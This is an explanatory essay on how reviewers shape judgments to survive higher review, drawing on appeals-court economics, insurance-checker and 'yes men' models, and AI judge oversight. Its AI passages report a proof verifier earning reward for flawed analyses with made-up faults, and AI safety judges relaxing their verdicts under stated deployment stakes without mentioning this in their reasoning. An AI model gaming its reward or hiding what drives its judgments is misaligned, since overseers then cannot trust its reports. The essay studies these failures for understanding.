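# When reviewers aim to survive the next review instead of being right: courts, workplaces and AI oversight

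## How layered review works and where its incentives can go wrong

In layered review, a lower reviewer judges a case and a higher reviewer may check that judgment and change it. Nearly every legal system does this through courts of appeal. Firms use it to check staff who approve loans or insurance claims, and AI developers use it to check the software that grades other software. A second review catches mistakes, but it also gives the lower reviewer a reason to think about what the higher reviewer will accept, which is sometimes different from what is true. Review-proofing means shaping a judgment, its grounds or its wording so that the judgment survives the next review, whether or not it is right.

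In a court system, the lower reviewer is usually a trial court, which hears the evidence and decides who wins. The loser may appeal, and an appeals court can then uphold the judgment, overturn it (a reversal), or send the case back for the trial court to decide again (a remand). The standard of review is how closely appeals judges examine a decision. It depends on the type of decision and ranges from a fresh examination to strong deference toward the trial judge.

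An insurance office has a simpler version, in which a claims handler approves or refuses claims and a quality checker rereads some of the files. The firm may never learn whether a refused claim was honest, so it may use agreement scoring, which grades the handler on how often the checker agrees. This involves no independent check, which would test the handler's judgment against something other than the checker's opinion, such as a known answer or a later outcome.

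In AI oversight, an AI judge is a language model that grades or compares other models' outputs, and a meta-judge is a model or person that grades the AI judge's judgments. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a system in which one small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes several answers to a prompt, scores each answer 11 times, and then acts as meta-judge by comparing pairs of its own judgments on the answer whose scores varied most. The winning judgments become training examples for the judge. Other designs use outside information. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) covers a method that draws its training pairs from a meta-judge's rankings and majority votes as well as from known correct answers, which are the only independent check among these sources.

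### Why organisations add a second reviewer

The obvious reason for layered review is to correct errors, and appeals do this without using many resources. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, pointed out that litigants often know when the court has made a mistake. If they decide whether to appeal, the higher court has to hear only some cases.

The prospect of correction also changes what the lower reviewer decides. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct award is 100 and an appeal costs each side 10. A judge who favours the defendant would like to award 60, but the plaintiff would appeal, because winning 100 at a cost of 10 leaves 90. To avoid an appeal, the judge awards 90, the lowest sum the plaintiff would not appeal.

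The judge in Shavell's model decides with the appeals court in mind. This improves the outcome because the appeals court in the model would reach the correct answer. Shavell says this assumption is strictly a fiction, since appeals judges have preferences too.

Shavell calls appeals "monitoring from below by an informed party", whereas a quality checker who samples files has to open a file before knowing whether anything is wrong with it. Sampling therefore deters bad decisions only if checks are frequent or penalties are heavy. If the firm checks one file in ten and corrects the errors it finds, the penalty has to exceed nine times what the handler gains from a bad decision to make honesty the better choice.

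AI developers have added a second layer of review because a grader can reach the right grade for bad reasons. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier, a model that finds faults in mathematical proofs and scores them 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward depended on how close its score came to a human expert's, so it could earn full reward on a flawed proof while listing faults that did not exist. The team then trained a second model, a meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of such analyses and multiplied the verifier's reward by its score. The average quality of the analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. Because the verifier was trained against the same model that measured the improvement, some of the gain may be a better fit to the meta-verifier. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a similar design, in which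 a meta-verifier rewards a verifier for agreeing with expert ground truth.

A second layer of review can also lead the lower reviewer to put in less effort. Feess and Sarel (2015), in *Judicial effort and the appeal system*, compare the trial judge to someone texting with autocorrect that fixes most typos, occasionally creates one, and audibly alerts the boss whenever it steps in. In the published version, *Judicial Effort and the Appeals System* (2018), they found that the effect on effort depends on how much the appeals court's accuracy relies on the trial judge's work, and that appeals raise effort when that reliance is heavy. Their laboratory experiment also suggested that reputational losses from reversal increase effort.

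*Do Judges React to the Probability of Appellate Review?* (Berlemann and Christmann, 2016) used case records from a German trial court and found that judges put in less effort when an appeal was unlikely, after allowing for the complexity of the case. Slacking off is a different failing from review-proofing, but it matters for detecting review-proofing, as explained below.

### Three reasons to agree with a superior

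At a hypothetical insurance firm, three claims handlers each refuse a claim, and a checker approves all three refusals. The first handler thought the water damage was recent, but changed their mind because the checker, a former surveyor who is usually right about such things, disagreed. The second thought the claim was fair, but refused it under the firm's rule against paying late claims, which the checker has the authority to set. The third still thinks the claim was valid under every rule, but refused it because the checker distrusts claims of this type.

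A reviewer may follow a superior because the superior knows better, because a legitimate rule requires it, or because the reviewer wants the decision to survive the next review. The first is a sensible use of evidence, and the second is part of the job. Only the third is review-proofing, but the files look the same in all three cases.

Researchers who study courts have the same difficulty. Klein and Hume (2003), in *Fear of Reversal as an Explanation of Lower Court Compliance*, examined 450 search-and-seizure cases from the US federal courts of appeals, which sit one level below the Supreme Court. In 354 of them (78.7%), the judges decided as a statistical model predicted the Supreme Court would have. Fear of reversal could explain this, but so could respect for the Supreme Court's authority, or an honest search for the legally correct answer in which precedent counts as evidence.

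These explanations differ in whether the chance of review matters. The former surveyor's opinion is just as good a guide on a file that nobody will reread, and a rule against late claims still applies to that file. Making a judgment review-proof helps the reviewer only if someone may review it and a reversal would hurt. The test for review-proofing is whether the judgment changes with the chance of review or the harm from a reversal while the evidence stays the same.

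The condition about evidence is easy to overlook. A handler who expects a check may read the file twice, notice something they had missed, and change the decision for a good reason, which is why the German finding about effort matters. A null result doesn't rule out that handlers are writing decisions to survive review, because a handler who does this out of habit will do it on every file, however likely a check is.

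Klein and Hume ran a version of this test. They estimated how likely the Supreme Court was to review each case if the lower judges ruled against the Court's expected view. The judges' agreement with that view was about six percentage points lower when the chance of review was 50% than when it was 10%, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of reversal drove their decisions. The evidence differed from case to case, so Klein and Hume had to adjust statistically for the judges' ideology and for how predictable the Supreme Court was. They also warned that trial judges, whom higher courts review far more often, might behave differently.

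With AI judges, an experimenter can hold the evidence fixed and change only the stakes. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three AI judges rate the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, and changed one sentence in the instructions about what the scores would lead to. The largest shift came on subtly harmful responses. One judge flagged 33.1% of them as unsafe with no stakes mentioned, but 23.3% when told that high scores would get the evaluated model deployed to millions of users. A keyword search of that judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so reading a judge's stated reasons is a poor substitute for varying the stakes. The experiment is not evidence of review-proofing, because the consequences fell on the model under evaluation and no higher reviewer was going to check the judge.

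### When honesty costs the reviewer money

Under agreement scoring, a firm pays a reviewer 1 whenever the reviewer's report matches the superior's verdict. A reviewer might be 80% sure that an answer is wrong but see only a 30% chance that the superior will call it wrong. Reporting "wrong" then earns 0.3 on average, while reporting "right" earns 0.7. A reviewer who cares about the pay will misreport the answer as "right".

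The calculation did not use the 80%, because under agreement scoring the reviewer's own belief matters only to the extent that it helps predict the superior's judgment. An independent check would make that belief count directly, since a reviewer scored on matching the truth would have an expected score of 0.8 for reporting "wrong".

The 30% could arise, for example, if the superior catches 35% of wrong answers of this kind and mistakenly condemns 10% of right ones. The chance of hearing "wrong" is then 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.30. The table keeps the reviewer's belief that the answer is wrong at 80% and varies the superior's accuracy.

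| Wrong answers the superior catches | Right answers the superior condemns | Average pay for reporting "wrong" | Average pay for reporting "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Once the superior catches more than 60% of the wrong answers, the reviewer does better by being honest. In the last row, the superior errs 30% of the time in both directions, and the reviewer still does best by telling the truth. Errors that fall evenly on both sides weaken the incentive to be honest but don't reverse it, as long as the superior does better than chance. The incentive can reverse when the superior's errors lean in a direction the lower reviewer can foresee.

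How far a superior must lean toward one verdict before a reviewer misreports depends on the reviewer's confidence. Even a good superior can distort reports on close calls. Take a superior who catches 80% of wrong answers and condemns 10% of right ones. A reviewer who is 80% sure that an answer is wrong does better by saying so. One who is only 55% sure expects the superior to say "wrong" 48.5% of the time, and so does slightly better by reporting "right".

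Economists call agreement scoring between equals "output agreement". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) gives the condition for this to support honest reports in the simplest case, where each person sees one of two signals. Whichever signal a person sees, they must think the other person is more likely to have seen the same one. The reviewer in the example thinks the superior is more likely to have seen the different one. Even where the condition holds, everyone can agree to give the same report every time and collect the full payment.

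*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes a game in which two players earn a reward if they give a picture the same label. One player recognises an Iberian lynx but doubts that the other will, so types "lynx". Lehmann calls such schemes "disguised guessing games". They fail to capture knowledge that only one player has. In layered review, the lower reviewer, who has often spent longer on the case, may have a good deal of such knowledge.

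Guessing other people's answers does little harm when those answers are accurate. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to predict other forecasters' answers and others to predict outcomes that would later be known. The two groups were equally accurate. Lehmann cautions that the first group was predicting the answers of "superforecasters", who had a record of accuracy, so participants had good reason to treat predicting those answers as the same task as predicting the truth.

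In courts, too, incentives depend on how predictable the reviewer is. In Shavell's model, when nobody knows how the appeals court will rule, the trial judge bases the decision on the average expected ruling. In one example, the correct decision is either 1 or 2, with even odds, and a judge who would otherwise choose 1 chooses 1.49, which is wrong in both cases. But if appeals judges have varied views that are right on average, and the trial judge can't tell which of them will hear the case, their individual leanings don't distort the trial judge's incentives. If the trial judge knows in advance who will hear the appeal, the decision may be quite different.

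Training can adapt an AI judge to a predictable bias in its reviewer without the judge having to guess what the reviewer prefers. The meta-judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tended to prefer longer judgments. Training on that preference would have made the judge wordier with each round, so the researchers discarded training pairs in which the winning judgment was too long.

The arithmetic leaves out reversal aversion, which is a judge's dislike of being reversed, apart from any concern about having been wrong. Formal models show that it can bias the rulings of even a judge who favours neither side.

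### What review-proofing looks like in practice

The reviewer in the example changed the outcome, which is the plainest form and the one that agreement scoring rewards most directly.

A reviewer can also keep the outcome but change the stated reasons for it. A trial judge might rest a ruling on a finding of fact, which appeals courts usually leave alone, even though the real reason was a reading of the law, which they examine afresh. Klein and Hume describe a tactic that counting only winners and losers would miss, in which a judge rules as he or she likes on one legal point and then uses another issue to decide the case the way the Supreme Court would.

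Another way to survive review is to ask the superior first. Before filing anything, the claims handler asks the checker how they would decide the claim. This is often ordinary consultation and a good idea, but it becomes review-proofing when the handler already has a view and asks in order to replace it with the checker's. The checker then reviews their own opinion, so the agreement rate is high, but the firm gets only one person's judgment while paying for two.

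Finally, a reviewer can avoid deciding, since a judgment that nobody made is hard to overturn. A judge can press the parties to settle, and a handler can mark a file "unclear" or pass it to a colleague. AI judges may tend to do the opposite. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that language models acting as judges too rarely chose the verdicts meant for evidence that does not point clearly either way. When told to list the evidence on both sides before ruling, the models usually wrote down the counterevidence and then ruled against it.

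## How fear of reversal can bias a judge who favours neither side

Economists who study appeals have mostly been optimistic about them. In their models, litigants appeal if they should have won but not if they deserved to lose, and higher courts correct the mistakes. Hübert (2019), in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, found that two changes to these models can reverse this conclusion. If judges dislike reversals enough and one side can mount a better appeal, even an unbiased judge will lean toward that side in close cases.

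### The optimistic theory and what it assumes

Shavell's case for appeals relies on losing litigants appealing only if they should have won. According to *The Judicial Hierarchy* (Kastellec, 2017), a review of research on court systems, this requires the appeals court to be more likely to overturn a wrong decision than a right one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 is at stake and the court overturns 70% of the wrong decisions it hears and 20% of the right ones. An appeal is then worth 70 on average to a litigant who should have won and 20 to one who deserved to lose. If an appeal costs 40, only the litigant who should have won would appeal.

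This sorting could break down if appeals judges relied on it. If only litigants who should have won appealed, a judge who noticed this could overturn every decision without reviewing the case, and litigants who deserved to lose would then appeal too. Shavell avoided the problem by assuming that appeals judges look only at what happened at trial and infer nothing from the appeal itself. Edward Schwartz criticised the assumption, and Shavell (1996) defended the analysis in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*.

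In Cameron and Kornhauser's model (2006), from *Appeals Mechanisms, Litigant Selection, and the Structure of Judicial Hierarchies*, appeals judges draw an inference from a litigant's decision to appeal. All the judges want the right outcome, and by the end of the trial both litigants know who should win, even if the judge does not. With a single appeals court, the decision to appeal separates deserving litigants from undeserving ones only if the court discovers the truth often enough to deter undeserving appeals. If damages are 100 and an appeal costs 10, the court must discover the truth more than 90% of the time.

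Adding a supreme court makes this easier. A litigant who deserved to lose gains nothing by fooling the middle court, because the opponent would appeal to the supreme court and win. Undeserving litigants therefore don't appeal, and the middle court corrects the real mistakes. Since no cases reach the supreme court, it would have plenty of time to decide one correctly if it had to.

In *Decision Rules in a Judicial Hierarchy*, Cameron and Kornhauser (2005) considered cases in which only the defendant is certain to know the truth. If the appeals court is good enough, a trial judge who is unsure should rule against the defendant, even when the defendant is probably in the right. The defendant will appeal only if the ruling is wrong, so the appeal reveals what the judge could not find out. Suppose 30% of defendants are liable and the trial reveals the truth half the time. In the other half of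 cases, the judge rules against every defendant, and 70% of those rulings are wrong. The appeals court overturns these wrong rulings, which make up 35% of all the judge's decisions, and no errors remain.

Real trial judges have nothing like that record. Hübert's dissertation, *Learning through Litigation* (2016), reports that in the year to March 2015, US appeals courts reversed or remanded 2,868 cases and federal trial courts closed 264,124. Many of the closed cases, however, ended without a judgment to appeal. Cameron and Kornhauser note that their scheme no longer works if judges have even a secondary wish to avoid being overruled.

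Shavell's 2006 model leaves out reversal aversion for a different reason. In the model, the judge always picks an award that neither side would pay to appeal, so the size of the penalty for a reversal doesn't affect the decision. This result requires the judge to foresee exactly when a litigant will appeal and to have a range of awards to choose from. If the judge can't be sure who will appeal, some cases reach the higher court and the size of the penalty starts to matter. The second condition fails when a judge must decide whether a driver was negligent, because there is no intermediate ruling to choose.

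### The judge's calculation

Hübert's model has two possible verdicts. Everyone involved agrees on the probability, π, that the plaintiff should win. The trial judge and the appeals court agree about the law, and neither favours a side. The trial judge gains δ if the case ends with the right result, whichever court reaches it, and loses k if the appeals court overturns the ruling. The loss k covers both the embarrassment and the work of reopening the case.

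Every loser can file an appeal for free, but winning one takes effort. The loser chooses an effort level a, between 0 and 1, which is the chance of finding out who should have won. The effort costs ca²/2, where c is lower for litigants with more money or better lawyers. Hübert treats the defendant as the stronger party, so the plaintiff's value of c, c_P, is higher than the defendant's, c_D, and both are above 1.

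If the plaintiff loses, the ruling was wrong with probability π, so a plaintiff who puts in effort a wins the case back with probability aπ. Winning is worth 1, so the plaintiff maximises aπ − c_P a²/2 by choosing effort π/c_P. By the same reasoning, a losing defendant chooses effort (1−π)/c_D. If c_P is 2, c_D is 1.1 and the case is evenly balanced (π = 1/2), the plaintiff's effort is 0.25 and the defendant's is about 0.45, so a defendant who should have won is nearly twice as likely to win the case back as a plaintiff who should have won.

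The judge foresees all this. A right ruling stands and earns the judge δ. A wrong ruling that nobody exposes earns nothing. A wrong ruling that the appeals court corrects earns δ − k, because the case ends correctly but the judge suffers a reversal. Comparing the two verdicts, the judge rules for the defendant when

(1 − 2π)δ + (δ − k)(π²/c_P − (1−π)²/c_D) ≥ 0

The term (1 − 2π)δ represents the merits, and an impartial judge would consider only this term. It is positive when the defendant is more likely to be in the right and negative when the plaintiff is. The fraction π²/c_P is the chance that a ruling against the plaintiff is wrong (π) and that the plaintiff then proves it (π/c_P). The fraction (1−π)²/c_D is the corresponding chance for a ruling against the defendant. The difference between these fractions shows which verdict is more likely to be reversed, and δ − k is the value to the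 judge of having a mistake corrected.

### When a judge would rather leave a mistake alone

The table shows how likely it must be that the plaintiff should win before the judge will rule for the plaintiff, with δ = 1, c_P = 2 and c_D = 1.1.

| Cost of a reversal, k | Belief needed to rule for the plaintiff | Side that benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | Plaintiff (weaker) |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | Plaintiff (weaker) |
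| 1 | 0.50 | Neither |
| 2 | 0.53 | Defendant (stronger) |
| 6 | 0.56 | Defendant (stronger) |
| Unlimited | 0.57 | Defendant (stronger) |

The bias changes direction at k = δ, where a mistake is worth nothing to the judge whether or not it is corrected, so the judge considers only the merits. When k is below δ, the judge wants mistakes to be exposed and so leans against the defendant, who is better at exposing them. Cameron and Kornhauser's judges rule against the informed litigant for the same reason. When k is above δ, the judge would rather mistakes went uncorrected and so leans against the plaintiff, who is less likely to expose them.

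If π is 0.55 and k is 6, a ruling for the plaintiff, whom the evidence slightly favours, has an 18.4% chance of being reversed, and a ruling for the defendant has a 15.1% chance. Ruling for the defendant therefore cuts the risk of reversal by 3.3 percentage points, but it also lowers the chance that the case ends correctly, after any correction on appeal, from 73.4% to 60.1%. To this judge, the lower risk is worth 0.20 and the lost accuracy only 0.13, so the judge rules for the defendant. With the same evidence and a k of 1, the judge would have ruled for the plaintiff. The ruling for the defendant is review-proofing because only the harm from a reversal differs between the two cases.

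When the judge loses nothing from a reversal, the bias makes the final outcome more accurate. If π is 0.4, a judge with k = 0 rules for the plaintiff, who is probably in the wrong. The case then ends correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 68% if the judge had followed the evidence, because the defendant is so good at appealing.

Dividing the condition by δ shows that only the ratio of k to δ matters. Caring little about the case can therefore make a judge lean toward the stronger side, just as an unusual fear of reversal can. In his dissertation, Hübert concludes that dispassionate judges favour powerful litigants more than committed judges do.

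The accuracy of a court therefore depends on who hears which case. In Hübert's illustration, judges have a 50% chance of an error-free outcome in the area of law that interests them and a 25% chance elsewhere. If 40% of the cases and 40% of the judges belong to one area and the rest to another, letting judges volunteer for cases gives 50% accuracy overall, while random assignment gives 38%. Courts assign cases at random partly to keep judges from choosing cases in which they favour a party. Hübert's model does not include such favouritism, so the comparison does not show that courts should abolish random assignment.

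### Why the appeals court goes along with it

The appeals court in the model knows that the judge leans toward the stronger side, and still affirms. Suppose the judge with k = 6 has ruled for the defendant at π = 0.55, and the plaintiff appeals but produces no proof of a mistake. A plaintiff who should have won would have found proof 27.5% of the time, so the lack of proof counts against the plaintiff. The court's belief that the plaintiff should win falls from 55% to 47%, so the court does better to affirm.

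With the costs used here, the appeals court does best to affirm the verdict, whichever it is, after an empty appeal if π is between about 0.23 and 0.59. Every threshold in the table is within that range.

The judge can lean only so far toward the stronger side. Making the plaintiff weaker increases the temptation to rule for the defendant, but it also makes an empty appeal less informative, so the appeals court is less willing to affirm. Whatever the litigants' costs, a judge in this model never rules for the stronger side once the chance that the weaker side should win is above about 59%.

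The limit depends on both sides being able to appeal. Shavell discusses people who contest benefit awards by the US Social Security Administration, where nobody appeals a decision in the claimant's favour. An insurance claims handler may be in the same position. Under Hübert's formula, with δ = 1, k = 6, a cost of 2 for the claimant and no appeal on the other side, the handler approves any claim with more than about a 35% chance of being valid. Nobody reviews the approvals, so no superior can stop this. The handler also leans much further than the judge in the earlier examples with the same k, and here toward the weaker party.

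### How reversal aversion can raise effort and accuracy

Before ruling, the judge in Hübert's model decides how hard to work on the case. If the work is reliable enough, appeals increase the judge's effort when k is above δ, because learning the truth can help the judge avoid a reversal. When k is below δ, appeals reduce effort, because the judge can leave the loser to find any mistakes.

The next table gives the results of Hübert's formulas for π = 0.55 and the same litigants. Effort e is the judge's chance of learning the truth for certain, and it reduces the judge's utility by e².

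| Situation | Verdict if the judge learns nothing | Chance the judge learns the truth | Chance the case ends correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals | Plaintiff | 23% | 65% |
| Appeals, k = 0 | Plaintiff | 13% | 77% |
| Appeals, k = 1 | Plaintiff | 23% | 79% |
| Appeals, k = 6 | Defendant | 65% | 86% |
| Appeals, k = 6, but the judge must follow the evidence | Plaintiff | 69% | 92% |

Despite the bias, the judge who fears reversal gets more cases right than the judge who doesn't mind it. But the bias lowers accuracy from 92% to 86%, partly because it reduces effort. Ruling against the weaker litigant already helps the judge avoid reversals, so the judge has less reason to investigate. Hübert shows that a judge who leans toward either side never works harder than one who follows an impartial rule.

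The average also doesn't show who bears the errors. At k = 1, a plaintiff who should win this case always does, so all the errors fall on the defendant. At k = 6 there are fewer errors, but they all fall on the plaintiff.

For judges whose k is above δ, Hübert's model predicts the link between appeals and effort that Berlemann and Christmann found in Germany, although other models of effort predict it too.

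### What the laboratory evidence covers

In a 2015 draft, Feess and Sarel planned an experiment to test how appeals affect judges' effort, with about 150 students playing either judges or potential thieves who could take money meant for a charity. Each judge starts with 1,200 units and can pay 400 to raise the chance of a correct verdict from 50% to 70%. A computer then delivers the verdict and sends half of the cases to a computerised appeal. For some judges, the appeal is 70% accurate whether or not they pay, while for others, paying raises its accuracy to 90%. In one version, a reversal costs the judge 500 units.

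Appeals can tempt judges to slack off because their effort may matter less to the final outcome. In this example, effort makes a correct final outcome 20 percentage points more likely when there are no appeals. If appeals are 70% accurate however hard the judge works, effort adds only 10 points, because the appeal would have caught some of the mistakes anyway. If effort also makes the appeal more accurate, the gain goes back up to 20 points.

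The planned fine alone was too small to make effort worthwhile. Effort reduces the chance of a reversal from 25% to 21%, or to 17% if it also improves the appeal, so a judge would spend 400 units to save at most 40 in expected fines. Students who worked harder because of the fine must have been close to paying for effort anyway, or had reasons beyond the money to dislike reversals.

Feess and Sarel's published results link higher effort to concern for others as well as to reputational losses. But the experiment, at least as planned, could not show whether fear of reversal biases verdicts, because the students chose only how hard to work.

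Students may also be a poor guide to judges. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (Holste and Spamann, 2023) found that in most experiments on specifically legal tasks, lay people behave very differently from judges. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experiments, offers some support for assuming that δ is above zero. It describes work in which participants made an effort for other people even though they had no stake in the result and had to pay for it themselves. Whether k is larger than δ for real judges is harder to establish, and the studies of US courts discussed below offer only indirect evidence.

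### Which assumptions matter most

The bias arises only if the litigants are unequal. If c_P and c_D are the same, the judge's threshold for ruling for the plaintiff is a belief of exactly 0.50, however large k is.

The bias also depends on the loser driving the appeal. If the appeals court rechecked a fixed share of all rulings, regardless of who lost, the threshold would again be 0.50. An insurance checker who samples approvals and refusals at the same rate therefore gives the claims handler no such reason to favour either, though the handler may still try to guess the checker's opinions. Hübert argues in a dissertation that banning appeals driven by litigants can leave society better off, for instance when the litigants are unevenly matched. In the example above, though, appeals improve accuracy at every value of k in the table.

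Hübert also assumes that losers can hide evidence but can't fabricate it, so a judge who rules correctly is always safe from reversal. If losers could lie, appeals courts would have less reason to believe them, and Hübert expects the content of their appeals would matter relatively little. In Feess and Sarel's model, appeals courts can overturn correct decisions by mistake, which gives judges who care about the outcome another reason to work hard.

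The winner does nothing during the appeal in Hübert's model, whereas in Cameron and Kornhauser's 2006 model the winner's willingness to keep fighting deters undeserving appeals. Real winners usually defend their victories on appeal, and a rich winner may do this better than a poor one, which would make it even safer for a judge to rule for the stronger side.

Appeals can also help the favoured side even when the judge doesn't fear reversal. In *Rent Seeking and Bias in Appeals Systems*, Friehe and Wohlschlegel (2019) modelled how much effort litigants put into the trial and the appeal. In their model, the possibility of an appeal makes the favourite more likely to win, because the favourite has more reason than the underdog to invest in the original trial.

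Some judges may even welcome an appeal. Levy's *Careerist judges* considers judges who want to impress their evaluators and finds that they contradict earlier decisions more than they should. A bold ruling that an appeals court upholds shows that the judge is talented, so an ambitious judge may risk reversal for the chance to show talent.

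## How people shape judgments to a reviewer whose views they can guess

In Hübert's model, the judge and the appeals court agree about the law and the strength of the evidence, so the judge never has to guess what the court thinks. A worker, by contrast, may report to a manager whose opinion the worker doesn't share but can roughly guess. Economists have worked out how pay can lead the worker to repeat that opinion to the manager, and psychologists have tested whether people do this even when nobody pays them to.

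### Why a manager would pay for agreement

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) presents the classic economic model, in which a firm judges its workers by a manager's opinion. Finding things out takes effort, and a worker on a fixed wage has no financial reason to make it. The firm would like to reward accurate reports, but if nobody will ever learn the truth, it has to use a form of agreement scoring. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) describes the model as rewarding the worker when the report is close enough to the manager's estimate.

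Rewarding a worker for matching the manager's impression works well if the worker has no idea what the manager thinks. Both are looking at the same thing, so a careful worker will usually come closer to the manager's impression than a careless one, and the reward encourages care. But once the worker picks up a hint of what the manager thinks, the report that earns the most is a guess at the manager's impression.

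In the model, the worker wants to conform only because the firm needs to make the worker try, not because anyone is vain or enjoys flattery. The manager doesn't have to be biased either. In the earlier example of agreement scoring, the lower reviewer misreported because the superior's errors leaned in a known direction. Prendergast's worker can misreport even when the manager's errors average out to zero, because a hint reveals something about the manager's error in that particular case.

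### A worked example

Suppose a worker at an insurance firm has to estimate the cost of repairing a flooded house. The manager has already formed an impression from some photographs. Let T be the true cost, measured from the usual cost for a house of this kind, so that zero means an ordinary repair bill. The other quantities are:

- M, the manager's impression, which is T plus the manager's error
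- W, the worker's evidence from visiting the house, which is T plus the worker's error
- H, a hint about the manager's view from some passing remark, which is M plus noise

The truth, the two errors and the noise are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, each with a variance (average squared distance from the centre) of 1.

The worker combines the evidence and the hint into a report, aW + bH. The best weights depend on what the worker is trying to predict. For any target X, they solve

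2a + b = cov(W, X)

a + 3b = cov(H, X)

Here cov is covariance, which measures how much two quantities move together. The 2 and the 3 are the variances of W and H, and the remaining coefficients are 1 because W and H share only the truth.

If the target is the truth, both right-hand sides equal 1, so a = 0.4 and b = 0.2. If the target is the manager's impression, the second right-hand side rises to 2, because the hint contains the manager's error as well as the truth. Then a = 0.2 and b = 0.6.

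Suppose each unit is $10,000. The visit suggests a repair bill two units above the usual (W = 2), and the manager's remark suggests one unit below it (H = −1). The worker's honest estimate is 0.6, or $6,000 above the usual bill, but the report that best matches the manager is −0.2, or $2,000 below it. The worker therefore reports a lower bill than usual while expecting a higher one.

An honest worker also gives the hint some weight. The manager has seen the photographs, so the manager's impression is evidence about the house and deserves a weight of 0.2. The other 0.4 of the 0.6 is review-proofing, and so is the worker's neglect of the visit.

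| Report | Average squared distance from the truth | Average squared distance from the manager's impression |
|---|---|---|
| Honest estimate (0.4W + 0.2H) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Guess at the manager's view (0.2W + 0.6H) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Taken at face value, the second report is twice as inaccurate as the first. It is also less accurate than the estimate of an honest worker who visited the house and heard no hint, which would have an average squared error of 0.5.

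A manager who understands what the worker is doing can undo some of the damage by subtracting the manager's own impression from the report. This leaves the worker's evidence plus half the noise in the hint in the honest case, and three times the noise in the other case. The noise remains because the manager knows their own opinion but not how the worker misread it, and the misreading outweighs the evidence.

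With no report, the manager's estimate of the repair bill has an average squared error of 0.50. An honest report lowers the error to 0.36, while a report designed to match the manager's view lowers it only to 0.48. So even a manager who fully understands what the worker is doing gets only a sixth of the benefit of an honest report.

The next table shows how this depends on the quality of the hint. The worker is trying to match the manager in every row.

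| Variance of the noise in the hint | Weight on the worker's own evidence | Weight on the hint | Manager's average squared error after reading the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the worker knows the manager's view) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| No hint | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 |

In the bottom row, paying for agreement does no harm, because the worker's best guess at the manager's view is also their best guess at the truth. In the top row, the report copies the manager's opinion, and the manager learns nothing from it.

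The hint also gives the worker less reason to visit the house. Without it, a visit reduces the average squared gap between the worker's best guess and the manager's impression from 2 to 1.5; with it, only from 0.67 to 0.60. The worker gains much more by listening for the manager's remarks. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the economics blog Overcoming Bias, makes this point about Prendergast's model: employees may earn a lot by studying the boss's opinion, but that effort is wasted for a boss who wants to know the truth.

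### What the firm can do about it

One option is to stop paying for agreement, which removes the worker's reason to lie but also weakens the incentive to work. Suppose a worker on a flat wage takes less care over the visit, so that the variance of the worker's error rises from 1 to 4, but reports an honest estimate. The manager's average squared error is then 0.47, slightly better than the 0.48 from a careful worker who is trying to agree. Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to give up incentive pay for this reason, even when workers don't mind risk. Weak incentives are more usually explained by workers' dislike of risk. In the model, firms also centralise more decisions than they otherwise would. In the example, a manager who ignored the worker's report would lose almost no accuracy.

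Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that the firm has to choose between effort and honesty. They show that under what they call integrity contracts, the worker will both make the effort and tell the truth. In the flooded house example, the firm might ask the worker for two numbers, the evidence from the visit and the hint, and use them to calculate the best guess at the manager's impression. If the firm paid the worker according to how close that guess came, the worker would have nothing to gain from misreporting either number, and the manager could see the evidence from the visit.

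A contract like this would be hard to use in practice, because the worker would have to admit to guessing what the boss thinks and the firm would have to know how reliable such guesses are. Under the simple version here, some pairs of false numbers would pay just as well as the true ones, and the worker would still earn more by listening for better hints.

The example also suggests that managers should keep their opinions to themselves until they have the report, but Overcoming Bias points out that real bosses who surround themselves with yes-men usually make their views clear. The post suggests that they may be displaying dominance, or that they have bosses of their own. If a higher boss judges a middle manager partly by whether the manager's subordinates agree, the manager gains by telling the subordinates what to think. The higher boss may then mistake their agreement for independent support.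 The post offers no data on how common this is, and one reader replied that disagreeing with management was fashionable where they had worked, partly because engineers liked to look cleverer than their bosses.

Managers may have better reasons to share what they know. In their own model, De Bettignies and Zabojnik remove the reason to conform by tying the worker's reward to the truth, as when a drug company learns from clinical trials whether its estimate was good enough. If the manager shares information beforehand, the worker doesn't waste time rediscovering it and can search in more promising places. But the worker may also work less hard, since the project's success now depends less on the worker's effort. De Bettignies and Zabojnik find that either effect can be larger, and that managers with more precise information share it less often. Secrecy has another drawback, because workers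 who suspect that their manager is hiding something work less hard even when the manager knows nothing.

Adding another layer of review can create yes-men. In *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel (1993) consider supervisors who play favourites when they hand out rewards. Firms could monitor these decisions directly, but supervisors may then report what the monitor wants to hear. Prendergast and Topel argue that firms will tend to use indirect remedies, such as making pay less sensitive to performance, attaching wages to jobs, and allocating rewards by bureaucratic rules that everyone knows are inefficient.

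### Experiments with known and unknown audiences

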